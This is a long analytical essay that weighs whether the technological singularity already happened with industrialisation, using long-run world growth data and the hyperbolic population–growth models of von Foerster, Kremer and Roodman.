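In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, the economist Brad DeLong (2013) supplies some of the history that Shalizi left out, starting with what people do all day. For most of history, typical humans hunted, farmed, herded, spun, wove, dug and built. In the richest cities of the North Atlantic and East Asia, only a small and shrinking share of people still do such work, mostly by controlling machines. The others teach, nurse, entertain, do research, or take part in the complicated dealings that distribute status and power and coordinate everyone's work. These societies have enough food, shelter and clothing for everyone.

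DeLong also offers a way to date the break. Before 1800, economies changed so little within a century that historians could treat them as the background to other events. The change was visible only over about 500 years. Since about 1750, economic change has been fast enough to be a major part of a single century's history. This claim is easier to check than most of Shalizi's list because it only requires comparing how people lived at the start and end of each century.

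DeLong divides the period since 1750 into two stages. The British Industrial Revolution opened up the possibilities until 1870, and the patterns of modern life took shape from 1870 to 2010. When he later republished the essay, he dated "the real singularity" to 1776–1914 but added that the transformation was still incomplete. Both can be true if the break came in the leading economies and is still spreading to the others. He estimated that in 2013 at least a quarter of the world's people lived much as their pre-industrial ancestors had, and only 5 percent lived in countries with an average income above $40,000 a year. He expected much of the history of the next two centuries to be about everyone else catching up.

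### How much one lifetime could change

The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson made a more personal version of the argument in an editorial for *Postscripts* magazine. His mother grew up in a small town in western Kentucky, thirty miles from the nearest city. People made the overnight steamboat trip there once a year, when they sold the tobacco crop. She later flew to New York in three hours for his wedding and got a phone call from a daughter in Thailand. Bisson thought that he and his readers, unlike her, would die in the world they were born into. In his view, the curve of change rose slowly for centuries, shot up around 1900 and has since flattened. He saw the iPod as just a refinement of the wind-up record player of his mother's youth, and the Moon rocket as a refinement of the Wright brothers' aeroplane.

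The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, compared the technological changes he had seen with those his grandmother saw. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the introduction of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Over those years, child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent. Nordmann, born in 1956, could point mainly to information technology and the contraceptive pill. He had also watched people walk on the Moon, "with little to come of it". He concluded that he had seen less progress than his parents, and less still than his grandparents. Nordmann used the comparison to attack the belief that technology is accelerating, not to argue that the singularity had already happened.

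A lifetime is a sensible unit for measuring this kind of change. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter asks whether anyone inside an intelligence explosion would notice it if everything sped up uniformly. People in 1900 thought no faster than their grandparents had, so they could notice how quickly the world was changing. Bruce Cohen, another of Nielsen Hayden's commenters, suggested that unpredictability began to matter when the future became unknowable less than a lifetime ahead. From then on, people lived long enough to see changes that their education had prepared them for badly.

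But Nordmann's comparison is uneven. He compared his own life up to about age 52 with roughly 80 years of his grandmother's, and he chose which inventions to count. A reader called TomC had the same impression as Nordmann but dropped it after listing what had changed since about 1957. The list had dozens of items, including container shipping, pacemakers, email and satellite navigation. TomC thought people forget such changes because there have been so many. A longer list doesn't settle the matter either, because someone still has to decide, for example, whether email matters as much as antibiotics.

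Even taken at face value, the two lives count against Shalizi's date of 1918. Television, antibiotics, nuclear power, computers and passenger jets all came later. If ordinary life changed most between 1880 and 1965, the singularity was only about half finished when Shalizi says it was over. Bisson's flattening curve depends on his belief that computers will never tell people anything that people haven't told them to, which is hard to reconcile with an AI system's 2026 proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.

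### Over, or still under way?

The essayist David Perell, in *The Singularity is Here*, also traces the singularity to industrialisation, but he thinks it is still under way. He removes artificial intelligence from a dictionary definition and keeps the part about "dramatic and irreversible change". His example of irreversibility is the car. Once most people drive, a megachurch beside the highway replaces the small local church, and a Walmart replaces the farmers' market, so even someone who would rather walk needs a car.

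Perell thinks cheaper transport started the process. It widens markets, which encourages innovation, which makes transport cheaper again. He quotes the writer Nick Szabo's estimate that the potential value of a land transport network varies with the inverse fourth power of transport costs, so halving costs would multiply the potential value by 2^4, or 16. Szabo warns that a power of four will usually be too high. A loop like this can speed up growth while costs are falling steeply, but it doesn't ensure that they keep falling.

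Perell dates the start inconsistently, to the beginning of the Industrial Revolution in one place and to the end of the sixteenth century in another. More seriously, he concedes in a footnote that the industrial singularity followed an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, and that economists such as Robert Gordon and Tyler Cowen see a slowdown from the 1970s. On his account, the transformation still governs people's lives but is no longer accelerating. Von Neumann's 1955 essay, which refers to an "accelerating industrial revolution", is a purer statement of the view that acceleration continues.

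| Author | When it began | Where it stands now |
|---|---|---|
| Shalizi in 2010 | The Industrial Revolution | Over since 1918 |
| DeLong | About 1750 | Established in the richest countries, still spreading elsewhere |
| Bisson | About 500 years ago, with the steepest rise after 1900 | Levelling off |
| Von Neumann in 1955 | The mid-eighteenth century | Accelerating towards a crisis |
| Perell | The Industrial Revolution, or the late sixteenth century | Still under way, but slower since the 1970s |
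| Farrell and Shalizi in 2026 | Two centuries ago | In a new stage, with AI |

The past-singularity and continuing-acceleration views largely agree about the nineteenth century but disagree about the present. If the singularity is over, new technology should mostly refine and spread a way of life that took shape generations ago. If the acceleration continues, each generation should see more change than the last, and AI is the latest product of a process that has been speeding up since the steam engine. Growth figures for the past century can help decide between the two views.

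Shalizi seems to have changed his view that the singularity ended in 1918. In 2026 he and Farrell wrote that it "began two centuries ago" and called AI "another stage in the Long Industrial Revolution", which is hard to reconcile with that end date. But they do not say that the process is getting faster, so they have not adopted the continuing-acceleration view either.

### Symptoms without the cause

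Vinge would reply that Shalizi's comparison matches the effects of a singularity but leaves out the cause. Under Vinge's definition, greater-than-human minds have to drive the change, and no such minds drove the Industrial Revolution. Shalizi also chose the six features he compared, which makes six matches out of six less impressive. His list omits features of Vinge's prediction that the nineteenth century plainly lacked. Vinge expected the transition to be faster than any earlier technical revolution and to end the human era, perhaps through extinction. The Industrial Revolution took more than a century and left humans in charge.

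The list does show that unpredictable technology and social upheaval can occur without any new kind of mind, so people who see them today can't infer from them that superhuman intelligence is on its way.

A defender of the past-singularity view could answer that the cause was present too, because collective systems already exceed any individual. Damien Sullivan made this point in 1998 about the companies that build Boeing 747s. Shalizi wrote in 2025 that markets, bureaucracies, democracies and scientific disciplines accomplish things that individual minds cannot. DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, calls such institutions "slow-AI" systems. Vinge can't dismiss the idea outright, because one of his routes to the singularity was a computer network that becomes superhumanly intelligent together with its users. He also proposed treating a well-run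 human team as a "combination organism".

Shalizi cannot easily give this answer, because he denies that the systems are intelligent. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) can, because it argues that human intelligence has always been a property of groups. It attributes earlier intelligence explosions, such as the arrival of language, to new ways of thinking together rather than better brains. In one of its examples, a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the wider economy, so the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

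The scribe's case shows that a system can do something none of its members understands, but not that the system could design a better successor, as Good expected his machine to do. People used ordinary human brains to improve Sumerian accounting.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), including Shalizi and Evans, give a reason to think this limit matters. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, they write that markets and bureaucracies are possible only because individual humans can perceive a changing world, revise their ideas about it and set themselves new goals. They add that without innovation there would be no point to imitation. If they are right, new ideas still come from human minds, and Vinge's bottleneck remained after the Industrial Revolution.

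### AI as another social technology

The *Science* article is mainly about large AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots. Farrell and colleagues argue that people should view these models primarily as a new way to use information that other people have accumulated, rather than as intelligent agents. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

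They compare the models with prices, election results and government statistics, which are also useful summaries that leave a lot out. The omissions can be dangerous. Central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the instabilities behind the 2008 crisis were building.

Farrell and colleagues think that comparing AI to printing and markets makes it potentially more important, not less, because advances in printing helped bring about the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. They also draw the practical lesson that people had to work to control such technologies, using libel law and peer review for print, and deposit insurance and financial regulators for markets.

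Farrell and colleagues accepted that an artificial agent is possible in principle, but in March 2025 they judged that all existing systems were far from the relevant human abilities and that making large models bigger would not turn them into agents. In his own commentary a month later, Shalizi wrote more bluntly that worrying about language models growing into uncontrollable general intelligences made about as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogues going feral. In a footnote, he said that if large models could accomplish feats beyond individual minds, he had no idea what those might be, and added, "Maybe we'll find out."

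The mathematical results of 2026 are good evidence against that footnote. A card catalogue directs readers to existing work, but the AI system produced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture that nobody had written before.

The comparison with markets is stronger, since markets also produce results that no participant put into them. Evans and colleagues report that when developers reward a model only for accurate reasoning, it begins to generate something social internally, debates between different points of view, and that these debates account for its advantage on hard problems. They also describe AI agents that copy themselves, give the copies parts of a task and combine the results.

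Even if AI is a social technology, it may also be an agent. A company works through social processes too, and it can pursue a goal over many years. Evans and colleagues treat AI as both, and want courts, markets and other institutions adapted to billions of artificial agents.

### What the dispute is about without the word

Vinge and Shalizi could agree on every event of the nineteenth century and still disagree about whether to call it the singularity. Farrell's *Understanding AI as a social technology* describes the current debate without using that word, as a disagreement about how long AI will take to have widespread consequences and whether it will become superintelligent and follow a disastrous agenda of its own.

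One change of regime doesn't make another less likely, so the past-singularity view settles less of this than its supporters suggest. Farrell wrote in 2023 that people who properly understand markets and bureaucracies will stop worrying about the singularity, because it already happened. A commenter called Evan, replying to Nielsen Hayden, compared history to water, which starts to follow new rules when it melts and again when it boils. Farrell and Shalizi say that AI may be comparable to markets, bureaucracies and democracies. If inventions of that importance made the nineteenth century a singularity, AI could help to make another.

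The substantive disagreement is about what limits progress. If the main limit is how well people pool their knowledge, the great institutions of the nineteenth century had already begun to lift it, and AI continues that process. If progress instead depends mainly on the supply of minds that can have new ideas, the Industrial Revolution left that limit largely in place, and machines that supply such minds would do something that markets and government ministries have not.

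## Has growth been accelerating since the eighteenth century?

The view that growth has kept accelerating can mean that total world output has grown at a rising rate, that output per person in frontier economies has done so, or that people have been inventing useful things faster and faster. Each claim needs its own evidence, because growth in world output can speed up without faster invention, for example when more children survive or when poor countries start using machines that rich countries already have.

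The growth rate of world output rose enormously between 1700 and about 1970, then fell and has roughly levelled off. In the frontier economies, growth in output per person sped up during the nineteenth century and has changed little for at least a hundred years. The pace of invention is the hardest of the three to measure, but estimates based on productivity show much the same pattern as growth in output per person in those economies.

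### How good are the figures?

The economist Angus Maddison first compiled the standard long-run figures, which a group at the University of Groningen now maintains. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* uses World Bank figures from 1990 onwards, extends them back to 1820 with the Maddison Project's growth rates, and relies on Maddison's own older estimates for earlier centuries.

To add China's output to Britain's, economists have to value both at the same prices, and the choice of prices affects how large each economy appears. Bolt and van Zanden (2025), in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, examine the biases of three such choices.

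*How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), background research for *What We Owe the Future*, a book on the long-term future, found only two serious attempts to estimate world output before the nineteenth century, Maddison's and Brad DeLong's. They are not independent, because DeLong took his income figures from 1820 onwards from Maddison.

DeLong (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present*, inferred average incomes before 1820 from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, world population had grown faster when average income was higher. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars. DeLong assumed that the same relation had held in earlier years. His figures for the eighteenth century are therefore good evidence that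 population growth was accelerating, but very weak evidence about how much each person produced.

Britain has much better records. In *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870* (2010), Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues estimated the country's output year by year. For crops, they multiplied the estimated area sown by yields from manor accounts, inventories of farmers' property at death, and later farm account books. They subtracted the grain farmers kept for seed or fed to working animals, and valued the rest at market prices. They then added livestock, industry and services, and checked the totals against wages and the calories people needed to live.

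Broadberry and colleagues found that British output per person grew by 0.48 percent a year between 1700 and 1870, compared with 0.20 percent a year in England over the previous four centuries. The 0.48 percent figure is close to the estimates of the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley, who in the 1980s revised down earlier figures for growth during the Industrial Revolution. The two sets of estimates are not fully independent, because Broadberry and colleagues built their figures for industry and services after 1700 on a method that Crafts and Harley had modified. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) point out in *When Did Growth Begin?* that if Britain grew more slowly after 1750 than people had thought, it must already have been richer in 1750, so a good deal of growth must have come earlier.

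### World output sped up until about 1970

In *Hyperbolic growth*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used DeLong's series to calculate how long each doubling of the world economy took. The table gives his figures from the eighteenth century to 1995, followed by two more recent doublings.

| Doubling ends | Years taken | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1765 | 200 | 0.3% |
| 1860 | 100 | 0.7% |
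| 1900 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 1940 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 1960 | 20 | 3.5% |
| 1975 | 15 | 4.7% |
| 1995 | 20 | 3.5% |
| 2015 | 20 | 3.5% |
| About 2037 (projected) | 22 | 3.2% |

The 2015 row comes from World Bank data in StatisticsTimes' *World GDP* (2024). The last row uses the same data through 2023, then adds growth of 3.3 percent for 2024 from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025). For 2025, 2026 and 2027, it uses the IMF's newer figures of 3.5, 3.1 and 3.4 percent, reported in Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026). If growth then stays at 3.3 percent, world output will reach twice its 2015 level in about 2037.

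Other measures shift these dates a little, but none shows a return to the 15-year doubling. The IMF's own growth rates, listed by year in DBnomics' *World*, imply that the doubling that began in 1995 took just over 18 years. The figures in the table use purchasing power parity, which values goods by what money buys in each country and so gives more weight to poorer countries, many of which have been growing fast. The slowdown is clearer at market exchange rates. According to StatisticsTimes, world output doubled in about 15 years from 1960, then in 22 years, then in 24.

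The acceleration was also uneven while it lasted. Most of it came in two bursts, in the mid-nineteenth century and after the Second World War. The doublings that ended in 1900 and 1940 took equally long, and in DeLong's figures the world economy grew by about 2 percent a year between 1875 and 1900 and slightly less between 1900 and 1940.

Christiano used the version of DeLong's series that makes no allowance for new kinds of goods, but DeLong preferred one that does. He reckoned that about three-quarters of what the world now spends goes on things that did not exist in 1800, and said he would be extremely unhappy if he could spend his income only on goods from before that date. He therefore multiplied total growth in output per person since 1800 by an additional factor of four, which he called somewhat arbitrary. In his tables, the adjustment adds about 0.7 percentage points to growth in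 every year after 1800, so it can't turn a slowdown within that period into an acceleration. Even in DeLong's preferred series, the shortest doubling took about 13 years, from 1956 to 1969, and the next took about 16.

### Alexander's case for 1960

In 2019 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that the world had been on course for an economic singularity until about 1960. He plotted the time the world economy took to double against the number of years remaining until 2020, using logarithmic scales. For most of history, the points lay close to a straight line that implied infinite growth early in the twenty-first century, but after 1960 doubling times stopped shrinking.

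The graph depends partly on the choice of 2020 as its end date. Its logarithmic scale stretches out the decades just before that date. With 2100 as the end date, the recent points crowd together and nearly fall on a straight line.

Comparing growth with the size of the economy instead of with the date avoids this problem. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which makes this comparison using DeLong's data, also finds that growth fell well behind the long-run trend during the twentieth century and that the acceleration reversed over the last 50 years. A reader of *Hyperbolic growth* made a similar comparison, noting that the world economy had doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate had fallen from about 6 percent to about 3.5 percent. The reader found no earlier case in which growth was slower after three doublings, apart from brief fluctuations, and suggested that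 the highest growth rates might already be in the past.

Christiano agreed with Alexander that growth had been slowing for about forty years, but he still expected the acceleration to resume eventually. He thought extending the slowdown indefinitely was more speculative than extending the much longer trend of acceleration.

Alexander's date is a little too precise. In DeLong's figures, world growth stopped rising in the 1950s. It was already about 5 percent a year early in that decade, stayed about the same throughout the 1960s and fell below 4 percent after 1970.

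In Alexander's explanation, more people had meant more ideas, and better technology had fed still more people, until couples began to have fewer children than they could support. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, and Roodman puts it at about 1 percent in 2020. The timing fits Alexander's explanation, though growth in output per person also slowed.

### Why the leaders' growth stayed steady

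While world growth rose from under 1 percent to about 5 and then fell to a little over 3, US output per person kept growing at about 1.7 percent a year. Population growth and catch-up by poorer countries explain the difference. The next table splits growth in DeLong's series into population and output per person. (The two parts do not always add up exactly, because of rounding.)

| Period | Population, growth per year | Output per person, growth per year | Total output, growth per year |
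|---|---|---|---|
| 1750–1800 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 1800–1850 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 1850–1900 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| 1900–1950 | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| 1950–1970 | 1.9% | 2.9% | 4.9% |
| 1970–2000 | 1.8% | 1.6% | 3.4% |

The world's population growth rate more than doubled between the first half of the twentieth century and the two decades after 1950, which by itself added a full percentage point to world economic growth. Growth in average output per person increased even more, although US income growth did not speed up.

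Catch-up growth can make world growth accelerate even when the leading economies grow at a constant rate. Suppose the leaders make up a tenth of the world economy and grow by 2 percent a year, while the rest grows by 0.2 percent. Total growth is then about 0.4 percent. If the rest adopts the leaders' methods and also reaches 2 percent, world growth rises fivefold. In practice, countries that catch up grow much faster than the leaders for a while.

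Japan and China are the largest examples. In *Chartbook 450*, the historian Adam Tooze quotes the economist Branko Milanović's calculation that income per person grew by 7.1 percent a year in Japan between 1952 and 1991 and by 8.1 percent a year in China between 1978 and 2022. Tooze estimates that Japan supplied just over a tenth of the increase in world output between the early 1950s and 1990, and China about a quarter of the increase between 1980 and the early 2020s. The leading economies grew at their usual pace during these decades. According to the lecture slides in DeLong (2023), *Econ 210a*, income per person between 1975 and 2020 grew by a factor of 20 in China, compared with 2.2 in the United States and 2.1 in Britain, or 1.7 to 1.8 percent a year in the latter two.

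Some of the acceleration in world output therefore came from an earlier change spreading to more countries. This supports DeLong's view that the richest countries completed the transformation first, and it is evidence against taking the doubling times as a sign that growth in the leading economies kept accelerating.

However, the steady US record is flawed evidence about the nineteenth century because the United States was not yet the frontier economy. In DeLong's slides, US income per person was only about 60 percent of Britain's in 1800, but the United States was well ahead by 1975. Some early American growth was therefore catch-up. In Britain, the leader at the time, output per person grew by only about 0.5 percent a year before 1870. Growth in whichever country was in front roughly tripled during the nineteenth century.

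Wage figures for English construction workers, which DeLong labels as guesses, suggest a similar pattern. Wages were no higher in 1800 than in 1430, but then rose 1.6-fold by 1870, another 2.5-fold by 1940 and another 2.8-fold by 2010. Average growth rose from 0.7 percent a year in the first of these 70-year periods to 1.3 percent in the second, but only to 1.5 percent in the third.

Nothing in recent data suggests that growth at the frontier has begun to accelerate again. *The Maddison Project* (2024), from the Groningen Growth and Development Centre, reports signs of stagnation in the rich core of the world economy. The IMF expects total US output to grow by 2.3 percent in both 2026 and 2027, according to Business Standard. Even with no population growth, US output per person would rise only a little faster than its long-run average. AI investment is supporting this growth, but much of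 the money is spent on imports.

### Has invention sped up?

Counting inventions requires deciding which ones matter, as the comparison between Nordmann's life and his grandmother's showed. Economists usually measure total factor productivity instead, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour, land and equipment. It rises when people find better methods, but also when institutions improve or trade expands.

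Bouscasse and colleagues estimated English productivity back to 1250 from wages and population, which are among the best-recorded economic figures for the period. When the amount of land is fixed, each additional worker adds less to output, so a larger population should mean lower wages. In its simplest form, their model is:

w = φ − αl + a

Here w is the logarithm of the real wage, l is the logarithm of the number of workers, φ is a constant, and α measures how strongly extra workers push wages down. The residual, a, is the logarithm of productivity. The Black Death gives one way to estimate α, because plague cut the population sharply for reasons unrelated to the economy. Between 1300 and 1450, the population halved and real wages rose substantially. By 1630, both were almost exactly back to their 1300 levels, so productivity could not have grown much in between. After that, wages and population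 began to rise together, which requires higher productivity.

On these estimates, English productivity did not grow before 1600. It then grew by about 2 percent a decade until 1800, and by about 5 percent a decade between 1810 and 1860. In *The Industrial Revolution*, the economic historian Gregory Clark describes a larger jump, from close to zero to close to 1 percent a year within about 50 years of 1800.

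Part of the disagreement is about land. Steam engines burned coal, so producers no longer needed fields and forests to feed draught animals and supply firewood, and a growing population put less pressure on a fixed supply of land. Bouscasse and colleagues count this shift separately from productivity. Without that separation, they find a much bigger break in productivity growth in 1810. But learning to run an economy on coal was itself a major invention, so their smaller figure probably understates how much invention contributed.

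DeLong's lecture slides estimate the growth of the world's stock of useful ideas up to the present, inferring it from income and population. The stock grew by about 0.15 percent a year from 1500 to 1770, by 0.44 percent from 1770 to 1870, and then by about 2 percent, four and a half times the previous rate. DeLong found no further acceleration. He asked his students whether the measure captures anything real or is a "mental-fictional cloud-castle". Since it depends on income and population, it can't independently confirm what the growth figures show.

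Growth can stay steady while the number of inventions rises if each one adds less to output, or if more of them are in areas that output figures miss. Inventions also take time to affect output. The mathematical and biological results that Jack Clark cited in October 2026 are too recent to have had much effect on productivity, so the data cannot yet show whether AI has changed the pace. There is no good evidence that invention's contribution to growth accelerated in the century before.

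### When did the acceleration begin?

The case for the 1600s rests largely on evidence about people's occupations. The historian Leigh Shaw-Taylor and colleagues collected occupations from more than 160 million records, including wills, parish registers and censuses. According to the University of Cambridge's *'Nation of makers'* (2024), the share of British men working in farming fell from 64 percent in 1600 to 42 percent in 1740. The share who made goods rose from 28 to 42 percent during the seventeenth century, well before the steam-powered mills. Many were weavers or metalworkers who worked at home for merchants. In *How important was agriculture before and during the Industrial Revolution?* (2024), Shaw-Taylor concludes that England and Wales were much less agricultural around 1700 than historians had believed.

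During the classic Industrial Revolution, the share of men working in manufacturing hardly changed, but manufacturing moved towards the northern coalfields. In Norfolk, the share of men working in industry fell from 63 percent in 1700 to 39 percent over the following century. Services grew fastest in the nineteenth century.

The essay *British industry grew much earlier than most economic historians realize* accepts the data but rejects the conclusion, because employment is an input and what matters is how much those workers produced. It describes seventeenth-century England as a commercial society, in which most people bought their food, and predicts that the Dutch Republic and the trading cities of Italy and Flanders went through the same shift without industrialising. This is a strong objection to calling the 1600s an industrial revolution, but a weaker one to the claim that growth had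 begun, because the productivity estimates of Bouscasse and colleagues, which do not rely on occupational data, also put the start at about 1600.

At 2 percent a decade, however, productivity would take 350 years to double, and nobody would notice the change within a lifetime. An acceleration that people could notice more plausibly began in the decades after 1760, though the evidence mostly points to the end of that period. Broadberry and colleagues find faster growth in British output per person from 1780 to 1801 and again from 1830 to 1870, while productivity growth picked up after 1810. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre dates the acceleration of the world economy to after 1820.

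DeLong puts most weight on 1870, when industrial research laboratories, large modern corporations and global trade came together. He estimates that if ideas had kept growing at their pre-1870 rate, the world would now have 2.7 billion people living on about $5 a day, and would not reach today's population until 2200. In his figures, the largest increase in the growth of ideas worldwide came in 1870. But within 300 miles of Dover, where the Industrial Revolution started, the largest proportional increase came around 1770, when the growth rate rose by a factor of four and a half, compared with two and a half around 1870.

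The dates mark different events. England's economy began to grow in the 1600s, British growth became noticeably faster between about 1780 and 1830, and growth at modern rates began around 1870. On the view that growth has kept accelerating, the eighteenth century is a reasonable starting point for world population or total output, but somewhat early for output per person.

### The verdict by period

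| Period | Total world output | Output per person at the frontier | Pace of invention, judged by productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | Accelerating slowly, mainly because population growth sped up | Slow growth, with some acceleration in Britain after 1780 | Slow and steady until about 1800, then faster |
| 1820–1870 | Accelerating | Accelerating | Faster than before 1800 |
| 1870–1950 | Faster than before 1870, but little further acceleration | Reaches its modern rate and then changes little | A large step up around 1870, then roughly steady |
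| 1950–1970 | Fastest on record, helped by population and catch-up growth | No clear acceleration | No clear acceleration |
| 1970–2026 | Slower, then roughly steady | Steady, with some signs of slowing | No acceleration in the data, and too early to judge the effect of AI |

The continuing-acceleration view fits world output for most of the past two and a half centuries, but not for the last fifty years. When von Neumann wrote of an accelerating industrial revolution in 1955, the world economy was growing faster than ever before. The past-singularity view better fits frontier economies, because their growth rates had largely stopped rising by the early twentieth century. Shalizi's end date of 1918 is roughly right if the singularity was the period when growth sped up in the leading countries. Most of the resulting growth in world output came later, when other countries adopted what those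 leaders had developed.

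## Was the acceleration part of a much older trend?

Economic growth may already have been speeding up for thousands of years when the first steam engines appeared. If so, the Industrial Revolution continued an older trend and needs no special cause. The strongest version of this claim is that growth has been hyperbolic since farming began, with the percentage growth rate rising as the population and the economy got larger. This claim is about total output, which for most of that time grew mainly because the population did.

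### The doomsday equation

In November 1960, *Science* published *Doomsday*, in which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. All three were in the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. They used 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They left out estimates that seemed to repeat another.

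Biologists normally assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers climb and then level off. Von Foerster and colleagues accepted this for creatures that communicate too poorly to do anything but compete. People can form coalitions, and a larger coalition may be better at overcoming natural hazards and improving living conditions. In the extreme case, all of humanity would act as a single player in a game against nature. The growth rate could then rise with population, as it does in the hyperbolic equation when B is above zero.

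Their estimates implied a B of about 1.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the number of people. Solving the equation gives a simple formula:

population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

The formula has the population becoming infinite in the year 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. The decimal corresponds to Friday, 13 November. Each doubling takes about half of the time remaining until then. For late 1926, 100 years before that date, the formula gives just under 1.9 billion people, which is about right. Its typical error over the whole period was 7 percent.

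Later economists have taken the exact date as a joke, and the article has others. It calculates that Napoleon could have predicted doomsday to within 30 years and Charlemagne to within 300. Run backwards, the formula puts the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. But von Foerster and colleagues were serious in recommending that societies find a way to hold families to just over two children. Otherwise, because technology had always kept pace with the number of mouths to feed, they expected their descendants to be "squeezed to death" rather than to starve. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* introduced von Foerster as the latest person to "cry extinction".

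The next table sets the formula's results for the middle of each year beside the population estimates that Roodman uses.

| Year | Formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2010 | 11.2 billion | 6.9 billion |

For about three decades, the world had more people than the formula predicted. According to the mathematician Brad Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead of the prediction in 1994, halfway to doomsday. It then fell far behind the prediction. On 13 November 2026, the world had about 8.3 billion people, according to United Nations projections, and the population was growing by a little under 1 percent a year.

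The growth rate peaked in 1968, eight years after the article appeared. The formula fitted nineteen centuries to within a few percent but did not predict this turning point. That is a good reason to distrust the extrapolation, though the equation could still describe the past well.

### More people, more ideas, more people

Von Foerster and colleagues had assumed that growth rises with population and shown that the assumption fitted. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied an economic explanation. It starts from a peculiarity of ideas, which is that inventing a better plough costs the same whether ten people use it or ten million. The argument has four steps:

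1. Output depends on technology, A, and on the number of people, p, who work a fixed amount of land. Kremer writes this as Y = A·p^α, where α is less than one because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Output per person is then A·p^(α−1).
2. When output per person is above subsistence, the population grows, and when it is below, the population shrinks. Better technology therefore leads to more people rather than richer people. If α is two-thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology ends up supporting about 3 percent more people.
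3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use the result. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many ideas, and technology grows at the rate g·p, where g is the inventiveness of an average person.
4. Putting the steps together, population grows at the rate g·p/(1−α). Its growth rate is proportional to its size, which is what von Foerster and colleagues had found.

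The argument applies to any group that shares ideas, rather than to each country separately. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but was richer because Belgians could use ideas from all over the world.

Step 3 is the least secure, since inventions may become harder to make as the easy ones run out. Kremer considers a version in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The population growth rate then rises with p^(2/3) instead of p, which is slower but still hyperbolic. The argument therefore still works if new ideas become considerably harder to find.

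The model also avoids doomsday, because population can grow only so fast. Once technology grows faster than that, incomes begin to rise, and if richer people choose to have fewer children, population growth eventually falls. Von Foerster and colleagues' formula had no such mechanism, which is why it failed so badly after 1990.

Kremer tested the prediction on a population series that starts a million years ago. Across 37 periods, growth was about half a percentage point a year faster for each additional billion people, and it was near zero when the population was near zero. In 10,000 BC there were perhaps 4 million people, and their number grew by 0.0045 percent a year. By 1960 the population was 3 billion, about 750 times larger, and it was growing by 2 percent a year, about 450 times the earlier rate.

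This fit is weaker evidence for an ancient trend than it looks. Every period with more than a billion people falls after 1800, and those few periods largely determine the slope of the line. Kremer showed that the result hardly changes without the periods before 200 BC, but leaving out the recent periods would be a more useful test of whether the trend is ancient. In his table, population grew by about 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 200 BC but by 0.04 percent a year over the first thousand years AD, even though there were far more people by then.

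### Four lands cut off by the sea

Kremer's other test does not require knowing when ancient growth sped up. About 12,000 years ago, melting ice sheets raised the seas and divided humanity into groups that could no longer learn from one another. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* calls this a natural experiment. The largest group lived in the Old World of Europe, Asia and Africa, and others lived in the Americas, in Australia and on Tasmania.

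At the time of the separation, everyone lived by hunting and gathering, so a larger area could hold more people. If more people produce more ideas, the larger lands should have advanced faster, and they did. When European sailors began to reconnect these lands around 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population. The Americas came next, with large cities and several kinds of agriculture. Most people in Australia still lived by hunting and gathering, and the Tasmanians had a smaller range of tools than the mainlanders.

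The order matches what Kremer's theory predicts, but there are only four cases, and the lands differed in more than size. For example, the Old World had far more large animals that people could tame. The comparison is best taken as support for step 3, the link from people to ideas. It doesn't show whether the growth rate climbed smoothly.

### Roodman's random histories

History does not follow a smooth curve, and earlier researchers mostly dealt with this by drawing the curve anyway and treating the misses as isolated errors. But a shock such as the Black Death also affects what comes later, because people who die of plague neither invent anything nor have children who might. Roodman built a version of the hyperbolic equation in which shocks carry forward. Informally, it is:

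growth rate = s·Y^B + δ + random shock

Here Y is gross world product, and s and B mean the same as before. The new term δ allows for steady loss, as when skills die out or buildings decay. A fresh shock arrives at every instant and affects all later growth. Economists use this kind of mathematics to price stock options.

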